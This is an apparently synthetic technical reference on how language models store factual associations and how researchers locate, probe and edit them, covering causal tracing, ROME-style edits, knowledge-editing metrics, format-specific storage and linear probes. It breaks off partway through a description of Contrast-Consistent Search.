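# General tools for reading and changing facts inside language models

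## What a general tool would have to do

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Training on very large collections of text leaves facts in the model. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it will continue with "Paris" without looking anything up. Millions or billions of numbers together yield that answer, and there is no entry for the tower that a person could open and read. Researchers have built methods for finding and changing these facts, mostly because training text contains mistakes and contradictions and goes out of date, and retraining a large model to correct one fact is often too expensive.

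A user might want to check whether a model contains the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, change it so that the tower is in Rome, and find out what else the edit changed. A false answer like Rome is a better test than a true correction because it would not have been in the model's training data, so it has to come from the edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tests its method on false statements for this reason. It writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and this report uses "fact" in that sense from here on. A richer claim, such as a story about why and how the tower moved, is a narrative.

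Meng and colleagues' project page gives examples from a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin produced text that treated the tower as if it stood in Rome, and a prompt about nearby sights produced places in Rome. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* tested the edit with other prompts, mostly on the older model GPT-2, and found that the edited model placed the tower in either Rome or Paris, depending on the prompt. A prompt that left out the words "Eiffel Tower" got a continuation about the Colosseum, as if the model had not been edited, and prompts about Paris still produced text that placed the tower there.

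### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer after another. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

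$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Each layer adds two terms, $a$ and $m$, to the old vector. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the hidden states of the same token and the tokens before it. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small two-layer network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into next-token probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. It outputs "Paris" if that token has the highest probability.

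The weights are the matrices inside the attention and MLP parts. Training sets them, and they stay the same in ordinary use, while the model computes new hidden states for each text. An edit to the weights therefore affects every later conversation about the tower, but an edit to a hidden state lasts for only one run of the model.

A language model uses two kinds of facts. It learns stored facts in training and holds them in its weights, for example that bananas are fruits. It gets context facts from the text in front of it. After "I poured out the bottle", for example, the bottle is empty. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) gives both examples. A news item in the prompt about the tower's removal to Rome would contradict the stored fact, and the model does not always follow the context. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J,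 a model with six billion parameters, a sentence from a person's biography and asked for the occupation. It ranked the right one first among 28 candidates only 55% of the time. In one of their examples, the prompt describes Anita's law office and the model goes on to call her a nurse. They note that GPT-4 handled most of these prompts, but that the same failure appears in newer models in subtler ways and with more complex text.

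A model can fail to produce a fact that is stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use only a model's behaviour to distinguish such failures from cases where the fact is missing. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when the prompt contains the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing word. They count it as known only if the model answers four questions about it, two in the usual direction and two reversed. Of 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing. The method requires already having the source passage and the right answer.

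### Where the aim came from

The idea of looking up facts in a language model goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). A knowledge base is a database of triples that a program can query with something like (Dante, born-in, X). Filling one from text takes a chain of tools that find names, match them to entities and extract relations. Many of these tools need hand-labelled data, and errors build up along the chain. Petroni and colleagues proposed using a language model to fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___" instead. This method needs no schema or labelling and can handle an open-ended range of questions. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object in such a sentence.

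Their test, LAMA, turned facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences and checked whether a model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, the best model, BERT-large, averaged 32.3% across 41 relations. A conventional extraction system, which had seen sentences aligned with the facts and had help matching names to entities, scored 33.8%. BERT-large reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as capitals, but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model might have learned which words occur together, without anything like understanding.

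A later review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), collects evidence that BERT's accuracy drops sharply when a prompt contains a negation or an irrelevant statement, and that it can guess some answers from surface cues in the wording. LAMA also accepted only answers one token long and relied on one hand-written sentence pattern per relation. *BEAR* (2024) criticises the one-token limit and LAMA's dependence on the gap-filling objective of models like BERT, and offers a replacement that also works for models that predict the next word. Perhaps the larger gap in the comparison, which these objections don't address, is that the owner of a knowledge base can read a record and rewrite it at the same address, while a gapped sentence provides only a way to read.

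Reading and writing then developed as separate lines of research. Probing trains small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property from hidden states. Editing tries to change a model's answers. The editing methods that Meng and colleagues list begin in 2020 with retraining that keeps the weights close to their old values, and go on to auxiliary networks that learn to propose the weight change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) count at least 17 papers on editing in 2023 alone. Also in 2023, Hernandez and colleagues set out to join the two lines with REMEDI, a method that uses one learned vector both to read a fact and to write it. They described it as a step toward "general tools for fine-grained inspection and control of knowledge in LMs".

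### Seven requirements

The requirements below are this reference's own synthesis, not an agreed standard. They draw on REMEDI's aims and stated limits, the usual measures of editing, and what people expect from a database.

| | Requirement | Test on the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It accepts any fact stated in ordinary language | A user can type any sentence about the tower, without a template or new training examples |
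| 2 | It reports what the model holds without a list of candidate answers | The tool returns "Paris" although nobody offered it Paris or Rome |
| 3 | It reads what actually drives the output | Altering the thing the tool read alters the model's answer to match |
| 4 | A change reaches other wordings, tasks and consequences | After the edit, the model plans a trip to Rome and puts the tower in Italy |
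| 5 | Nothing else changes | Every answer that does not depend on the tower's location stays as it was |
| 6 | It works for stored and context facts | The tool can read and change the location whether it came from training or from the prompt |
| 7 | It survives thousands of changes and can undo them | After thousands of other edits the tower is still in Rome, and withdrawing that one edit puts it back in Paris |

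A general tool would have to work with ordinary language and open-ended reading because of two limits that Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge in REMEDI. REMEDI has to learn its editing function from examples that each contain a prompt, an entity, an attribute and a target word. To detect a missing fact, the user must also supply the correct attribute and a false one for comparison. A user who wants to find out where a model places the tower may not have either attribute, and would have less need of the tool if they had both.

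Requirement 3 exists because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't influence what the model writes next. Hernandez and colleagues cite several studies on this point and give it as their reason for not building an editor out of an ordinary probe. A probe might find "Paris" in the hidden state for "Tower" even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its answer. The probe's accuracy cannot rule this out, so the test has to be an intervention.

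The standard measures of editing cover part of requirements 4 and 5. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Reliability, also called efficacy, is the share of direct questions that get the new answer. Generality measures whether the model gives the same answer when the question is rephrased, and locality measures whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Rephrasing is a weak test of generalization. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) calls for edits to generalize to complex tasks they never mentioned, and describes a consensus in the field that current editing is extremely poor at this.

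Requirement 6 excludes a tool that only edits weights. Such a tool can replace a stored fact, but as Hernandez and colleagues point out, it cannot correct a mistake about information in the prompt. REMEDI edits hidden states and can do both, but someone must apply the change each time the model runs.

The last requirement is modeled most closely on databases, which accept any number of updates and can roll one back. An edited model keeps no log of its changes, though the old fact may well survive in it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single sparse mask, which suppresses a small part of the network, recovered the original answers for over 80% of the edits used to train it and 70% of edits not used in training. This is useful for undoing edits, but it is a problem for anyone who edits a model to erase something. The mask also falls short of a database's rollback, because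 it reverses edits in general rather than withdrawing only the tower's move and keeping every other change.

### Why a change that spreads is hard to contain

Requirements 4 and 5 are in tension, and even a perfect tool would leave part of the problem, because a tester can't check that nothing else changed without knowing what should have changed. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then it is in Italy, and its height is presumably the same. But the new location doesn't determine whether Gustave Eiffel's company worked in Rome or someone moved the tower later, or what stands on its old site in Paris.

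Hase and colleagues argue that such questions make editing a case of belief revision, a problem that philosophers have worked on for decades without agreeing on a solution. One of their examples is the statement that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and nobody can say what probability an edited model should then give to "Obama is American". An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or evidence, which a person would use to decide what else to revise. And the right conclusion depends on the model's existing beliefs, so two models could respond differently to the same edit and both be rational.

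A database doesn't have this problem because it draws no conclusions. If someone changes the tower's city to Rome, its country stays France until someone changes that entry too. Hase and colleagues leave open whether language models are more like agents that keep their beliefs consistent or more like databases that people curate. To meet the requirements above, a tool would have to carry a change through to its consequences, as an agent would, and keep it from affecting unrelated facts, as a database does automatically.

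The other part of the trouble is mechanical, because the same weights serve many facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, treat wanted spread and unwanted damage as two responses to one weight update. Take a weight matrix in an MLP block, and call the vector that enters it for a given fact that fact's key, $k$. The edit adds a change $\Delta$ to the matrix so that the output for the tower's location shifts by $r = \Delta k$. Now suppose that the output for some other fact must stay exactly the same, and that the cosine between the two keys, a measure of how far they point the same way, is $d$. Then

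$$\|r\| \le B\,\|k\|\,\sqrt{1-d^2}$$

where $B$ caps the size of the weight change. With unrelated keys, $d$ is zero and the second fact costs nothing. At $d = 0.9$ the largest possible shift falls to about 44% of what it was, and at 0.99 to about 14%. Facts about one subject are the hard case, because an editor like that of Meng and colleagues computes the key from the subject's name, so the tower's location and its architect have nearly the same key. The bound is somewhat too strict as a guide to behaviour, since an output vector can shift a little without changing the model's answer about the architect. Closeness also has its uses: it can help an edit carry over to related facts that ought to change with it.

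An editor can preserve the facts that should stay the same by giving up on updating related facts that should change. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) found that methods that change only selected weights score high on reliability and locality, but on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of false statements, they struggle to extend an edit beyond the direct question. Huang and colleagues found that editors had trouble with both tasks on a benchmark of related facts. Across five editors on GPT-J, an average of 62.53% of the facts that should have changed did. Among the facts that should have stayed the same, the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one in 64.74% of cases.

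Some of the conflict between the two aims comes from how an editor works, so a better editor can gain on both. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to find related facts, had the widest spread of the five editors, at 68.23%, and did the least damage, though it still spoiled 54.46% of the facts it should have left alone. AlphaEdit had nearly as wide a spread but did the most damage, spoiling 71.19%.

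## How a model stores and recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues built an editor that changes one weight matrix in one layer. They chose the matrix using causal tracing, an experiment to find the hidden states that carry a fact from the prompt to the answer.

### Causal tracing

The method compares three kinds of run on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model answers "Seattle", and the experimenter records every hidden state. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The model loses track of which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The restoration run has the same noise, except that the experimenter puts one hidden state, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. The later layers then compute from this mixture. Repeating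 the restoration run for every token and layer gives a map of how much each hidden state matters. Its score is the indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

where $P(o)$ is the probability of the right object.

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state for the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States just before the answer also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

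Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention contributions separately, across a window of neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) also uses a window, on the grounds that one layer's contribution is too small to matter much by itself. Meng and colleagues also restored hidden states while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then stopped helping, but restoring higher layers helped about as much as before, which points to the MLPs in between.

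From this they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take a vector representing the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies the result to the final token. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any fact. The trace doesn't fully support these claims. Only the subject's tokens receive noise, so the map shows where the model processes the subject's name, not which weights hold "Seattle". The strongest point on the map also may not be the best place for an edit.

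*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) looks within layers, using an attribution method to find individual MLP neurons that help express a given fact. Each neuron is one number in the block's inner layer. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. Two preliminary case studies used the neurons to update or erase facts. The experiments relied on fill-in-the-blank sentences and left open whether a model can reason with a fact stored this way. Meng and colleagues instead view a fact as a link between two directions, a key and a value, carried by the whole matrix rather than by single neurons.

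### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which hidden states matter but reveals little about how the model gets from one to the next. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this in GPT-2 and GPT-J by blocking parts of the computation. The study used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly.

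Only attention moves information between tokens, so one experiment stopped the final token from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45% at earlier layers. The final token seems to take in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

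The hidden state at the subject's last token accumulates information about the subject through the layers. Geva and colleagues turned that hidden state into a ranking of words, using the step that the model normally applies only after its last layer. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Leaving out common words, the share of the top 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks at that token cut the share by about 88% on average, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

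Attention then usually extracts the answer. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the vector that attention added to the final token pointed more strongly to the answer than to any other word in at least one layer. The MLPs did this for 31.3%. Attention does more than copy the subject's hidden state, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average. The final token already holds the relation, which selects one attribute out of many.

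This three-step account agrees with causal tracing on the role of MLPs at the subject's last token, but it also places some facts in attention heads, the units that work side by side in an attention layer. The weights of an attention head linked the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. This evidence is approximate because turning a hidden state into words works poorly in early layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a larger difference between model families. Early MLPs play the key role in GPT-style models, but factual recall depends more on attention in models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

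### Diffusion models

All of these models process text from left to right, so a token never receives information from the words after it. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower can be found in" give the same hidden state for "Tower". This left-to-right order might be the only reason recall starts from the subject. Researchers can check this with masked diffusion models, which begin with blanks and fill them in over several steps, because every token in these models can attend to words on both sides.

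Park and Jo traced facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and in a left-to-right model of matching size for each. In all four, the main early effect came from early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. LLaDA is the better evidence because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, its left-to-right counterpart, and may have inherited the location. The effect was weaker and more spread out in both diffusion models than in their counterparts, even for facts that both models in a pair gave with similar confidence. Qwen2.5 also had some early attention effect, but its MLPs still mattered more, which doesn't fit well with the 2025 result for Qwen.

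Studies agree only roughly on the location. *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) traces facts across the filling-in steps as well as the layers, and places them in layers 8 to 19 of 32, at around steps 1–2 of 8. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, put the lookup in LLaDA in earlier layers, 0 to 8. They masked the subject instead of adding noise, and measured what share of the lost probability each restoration recovered. Restoring the first layer's attention recovered 24%, restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. No single MLP layer accounted for more than about 3%. A second peak in layers 18 to 25 was many small effects that a ten-layer window had added together.

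Guo and colleagues also studied the first attention layer's contribution. When they let the subject's tokens attend only to the words of the relation, 84% of the layer's effect remained. The subject's hidden state therefore already contains the wording of the question when the MLPs look up the fact. The same happens at the object when the object is visible and the subject is the blank. In a diffusion model, each wording and each direction of the question gives a somewhat different key, so a fact has a region of keys rather than the single key that causal tracing seemed to imply.

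### Whether one store serves every question

Nearly all of these experiments test recall by giving the model a blank to fill or a sentence to complete. People also ask for facts with direct questions, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false questions, and a knowledge base would answer all of them from one record. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

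One study used 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations, and asked for each fact in six formats with ten wordings per format. It ran these prompts on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are copies of the model saved during training. A fact counts as having emerged in a format at the first checkpoint where the model gives the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after a correction for guessing. A format counts as having emerged once a quarter of the facts have emerged in it.

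Suppose the model can complete the sentence about France's capital by training step 85,000 and can handle multiple-choice questions from step 99,000. If both formats use the same store, the model should be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. In general,

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

where $E(f,t)$ is the step at which fact $f$ emerges in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ is the earliest step at which it emerges in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the step at which the format emerges.

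| Format | Example | Format emerges at | Testable facts that emerged on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
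| Negative multiple choice | Which option is not the capital? | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Verification | True or false: the capital is Paris | late long-context stage | 65.3% |

Elhelo and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format, leaving out pairs that couldn't test it, such as a fact paired with the format in which it first emerged. In 47.9% of the tested pairs, the fact emerged late or not at all. The figure was 50.3% for a related model with 32 billion parameters. A looser or stricter threshold hardly changed the result for the smaller model, but a threshold of 0.8 lowered the larger model's figure to 33.5%.

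Some of these failures may have a simpler explanation than separate stores. Picking Paris from four cities takes less knowledge than producing it, so a single weak record could be enough for multiple choice but not for sentence completion. Consistent with this, facts that emerged in sentence completion appeared on time in other formats in 62–94% of cases. For facts that emerged in either kind of multiple choice, the rate was only 3–42%, excluding verification. Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that recognition formats need less knowledge of a fact.

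They ran a statistical test to separate difficulty from storage. They reasoned that if one store serves every format, the log-probability of a right answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. The data contradicted this at every checkpoint. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact and 39% for differences between wordings. But even a single store doesn't have to produce a sum, because a probability cannot rise above one. The model may answer a well-known fact almost perfectly in every format while its score on a weaker fact varies widely with the format. In the test, that would look like an interaction between fact and format.

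### Masks for one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues switched to OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to look for the storage directly. They dropped sentence completion from the formats and added questions that need two facts in a row. For each fact and format, they trained a mask that turns attention heads and MLP neurons on or off, to select a small group of these components.

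The components had to be necessary, sufficient and specific. For the open question about France's capital, they are necessary if the model stops answering "Paris" when the researchers switch them off. To test sufficiency, the researchers replace "France" with a meaningless placeholder and paste in the values the components had for the original question. If the model answers "Paris" again, the components carry enough information to retrieve the fact. They are specific if neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats or other countries' capitals in the same format. The researchers trained the masks on some wordings and tested them on others, and they also held back some of the other facts.

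The representative example uses the official languages of 22 countries in OLMo-2-7B. Switching off the selected components lowered accuracy on the target fact and format by 29–89% relative to the starting level. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. In the sufficiency test, the components restored 69–102% of the accuracy that the placeholder had removed. On Gemma-2-27B, switching off the components lowered the target accuracy by 10–93% and changed the other accuracies by at most 2%.

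It is less clear what a mask can prove when its training rewards specificity. The training objective penalises damage to the same fact in other formats, so the search steers away from components that several formats share. The model could therefore have a shared record of the fact that the mask leaves out. Elhelo and colleagues respond to the concern about search artefacts by pointing to the held-out wordings and facts. These show that the masks didn't simply fit particular prompts. But training and testing used the same formats, so the results don't show that the masks would be specific in a new one.

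The results are also evidence against a shared store with a separate reader for each format. Switching off such a reader should harm every fact in its format, and switching off the store should harm the fact in every format. Neither happened, but the training objective penalises both outcomes. This also weakens the evidence from the small overlap between masks for the same fact. The overlap averaged about 5% of neurons even when the researchers allowed the masks to overlap freely, though this was still more than ten times the overlap of random selections.

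Researchers could divide the wordings of a single format into two arbitrary groups and train masks to separate them. If those masks worked equally well, the separation between formats would reflect the power of the search. Researchers could also train a mask to remove a fact from every format at once, which would show whether the formats also share some components. For now, the masks show that a model contains components that matter a great deal for one fact in one format and very little for the other formats tested, but not that those components hold the whole fact.

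Elhelo and colleagues tested the masks on step-by-step reasoning, which the masks were not trained on. Gemma-2-9B was asked to name a landmark's country. Switching off the components for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. They then switched off the components for a different format, choosing the most damaging one for each fact. This lowered direct accuracy by at most 8% and accuracy after reasoning by 11–31%. They conclude that reasoning draws on the encodings of several formats. The result also means that the components are less tied to one format than they appear to be when the model answers directly.

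### Encoding, recall and recognition

Reasoning has a similar role in the work of Calderon and colleagues on facts that a model has encoded but doesn't know. They sample eight answers to each question $q$ and compute $g(q)$, the share of correct answers among those that they can mark as correct or incorrect. For a fact $f$,

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in \mathcal{Q}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

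Here $\mathcal{E}_f$ holds two prompts built on the Wikipedia passage, and $\mathcal{Q}_f$ holds the four questions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of the two prompts, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. Part of the gap between what the best models had encoded and what they could recall therefore comes from the definitions.

Comparisons between groups of facts are more informative, because the same definitions apply to each group. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reversing a question also lowered recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reversed questions were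 no harder when the models could choose the answer from a list. Reasoning helped mainly with facts that a model had encoded, and it recovered only 5–20% of the others.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model stores the fact but has trouble recalling it. Elhelo and colleagues explain similar failures by separate storage of the fact for each format. A model's answers alone can't show which explanation is right, because the model could fail on the same questions whether the fact is hard to recall from them or is stored in several copies, some of which are missing.

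Recognition and recall also develop at different points in training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models from four families 150 invented facts, each stated in ten paraphrased sentences. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training included no questions about the facts. The models learned to judge whether an answer was correct before they could produce it. Judging is easier, but models were scored on rejecting false answers as well as accepting true ones, so a model that always said yes would have scored no better than chance. The training loss did not show when the gap between the two abilities opened or closed.

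This seems to contradict the OLMo-3 results, where verification was the last format to emerge. But OLMo-3 was learning to handle true-or-false questions while it learned facts, whereas the models of Davidson and colleagues could already handle both formats before learning the new facts. Recognition probably comes first only when a model can already do the task.

When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The researchers also replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones, without indicating that the old answers were now wrong. The models switched to producing the new answers but accepted both the old and the new ones as correct.

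### What a tool would have to find

A model may not store a fact in a single place. If a tool reads "Paris" from the hidden state for "Tower" while the model completes a sentence, that is evidence about how the model completes that sentence. The model might use other components to classify "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true or false. An edit that changes the answer to Rome in one format could therefore leave it as Paris in another, and a test that only prompts for the tower's city would miss this. The tool would need to check several formats and test separately whether the model still accepts the old answer.

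The subject's last token is still a reasonable place to start in left-to-right models, because the prompt's final token gets much of its information about the subject from there. But the hidden state at the subject's last token depends on everything before it, including any instruction that comes before the subject, such as "Determine whether the following statement is true". The format of the question can therefore change the hidden state that a tool reads.

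## Reading facts with trained probes

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading a fact from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a probe predicts whether a landmark is in France, and the hidden state is $(3, -1)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(0, 1)$ for the Colosseum. With $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -3$, the sum for the Eiffel Tower is $6 - 1 - 3 = 2$, which gives a probability of 0.88. The sum for the Colosseum is $-2$, which gives 0.12.

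To train such a probe, a researcher runs the model on many landmarks whose country is known, saves one hidden state for each and labels it 1 or 0. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model's weights don't change. The researcher tests the probe on landmarks outside the training set, and often trains one probe per layer to find where the property is easiest to read.

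### Attributes, statements and answers

Researchers use three kinds of probes to read facts. An attribute probe takes the hidden state of a subject and picks one of a fixed set of values, such as a country. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses one to predict which countries share a border. A truth probe takes a whole statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and estimates whether it is true. It usually reads the hidden state of the last token, because in a left-to-right model only that token can draw on the whole sentence. An answer probe takes a question and a candidate answer and estimates whether the answer is correct.

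Only the attribute probe can return an answer, such as "France", that the user hasn't supplied. The others evaluate what the user supplies. An answer probe can also be accurate without reading the fact. If the model's hidden states differ when its confidence is low, the probe can learn to label low-confidence answers as wrong, and those labels will often be correct.

### What a probe learns from its own training

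A probe is a small model, so it may learn a task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

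A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could memorise far more. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited spurious features, but it doesn't prove that the property is absent.

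*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on the random labels of a control task comes from the probe alone. It tested a probe that works by prompting the model. This probe scored 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests in the paper had suggested that it learned little by itself. A hidden state that clearly identifies its word makes any list of word labels easier to memorise, so the score also depends on the model.

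Memorising individual words matters less with facts, because a careful researcher tests the probe on new subjects. But the probe can still learn patterns that many subjects share. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how much these patterns can contribute to accuracy. They studied trained prompts, which have the same problem as linear probes. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the written words around a subject with vectors, and training adjusts the vectors until BERT fills the gap with the right object. On LAMA, the benchmark of Petroni and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 48.6%, with none of the training facts in the test.

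Trained prompts may outscore hand-written ones partly because they learn patterns in their training data, not only because they draw more facts out of BERT. Zhong and colleagues tested how well such patterns predict the answers, using classifiers that never used BERT. Always guessing a relation's most common object in the training data gave 17.3% accuracy. A classifier that also used the words in the subject's name reached 24.6%, and 62.0% for manufacturers, since it could learn that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. In a random-model control, they also trained prompts for a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, which contains no facts. OptiPrompt still got some right answers out of it, mostly by making it produce the most common object.

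They then split the benchmark into 10,546 easy facts, which at least one model could predict from the training data alone, and 23,493 hard ones. OptiPrompt improved on the hand-written prompts by 34 points on the easy facts, but by less than 9 on the hard ones. The gain on hard facts suggests that better prompts recover more from BERT, although some hard facts may still be predictable in ways those models missed. Training also introduced mistakes. Antarctica was the answer for 72% of the examples about continents, and OptiPrompt placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

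A control has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when pasted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

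### Information the model doesn't use

Even if a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information it finds. One way to test for this is to remove the probe's direction from the hidden state and let the later layers continue from the result:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In the example above, $\|w\|^2 = 5$. For the Eiffel Tower, $w \cdot h$ is also 5, so $h' = (3,-1) - (2,1) = (1,-2)$. For the Colosseum, $h' = (-0.4, 0.8)$. Since $w \cdot h'$ is zero for both, the probe gives each landmark a probability of 0.05 and can no longer distinguish the two. The parts of the hidden states at right angles to $w$ are unchanged. If the model still places the tower in France, its answer didn't depend on that direction at that token and layer.

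Neither result is conclusive. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information, at a different token or in a direction that a newly trained probe would find. If the answer does change, the removal may have damaged something else along the same direction, so the experimenter should also remove other directions that account for a similar share of the hidden state, for comparison. The evidence would be stronger if pushing the hidden state the other way along $w$ made the model place the tower outside France. That would come close to meeting requirement 3, that altering what the tool read should alter the answer to match.

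### Directions for truth

A truth probe needs statements that someone has already labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to do without the labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Call these texts $x^+$ and $x^-$. One of them must be true and the other false. CCS collects the hidden states for many such pairs and subtracts the average of each group from its members, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". It then trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise

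$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

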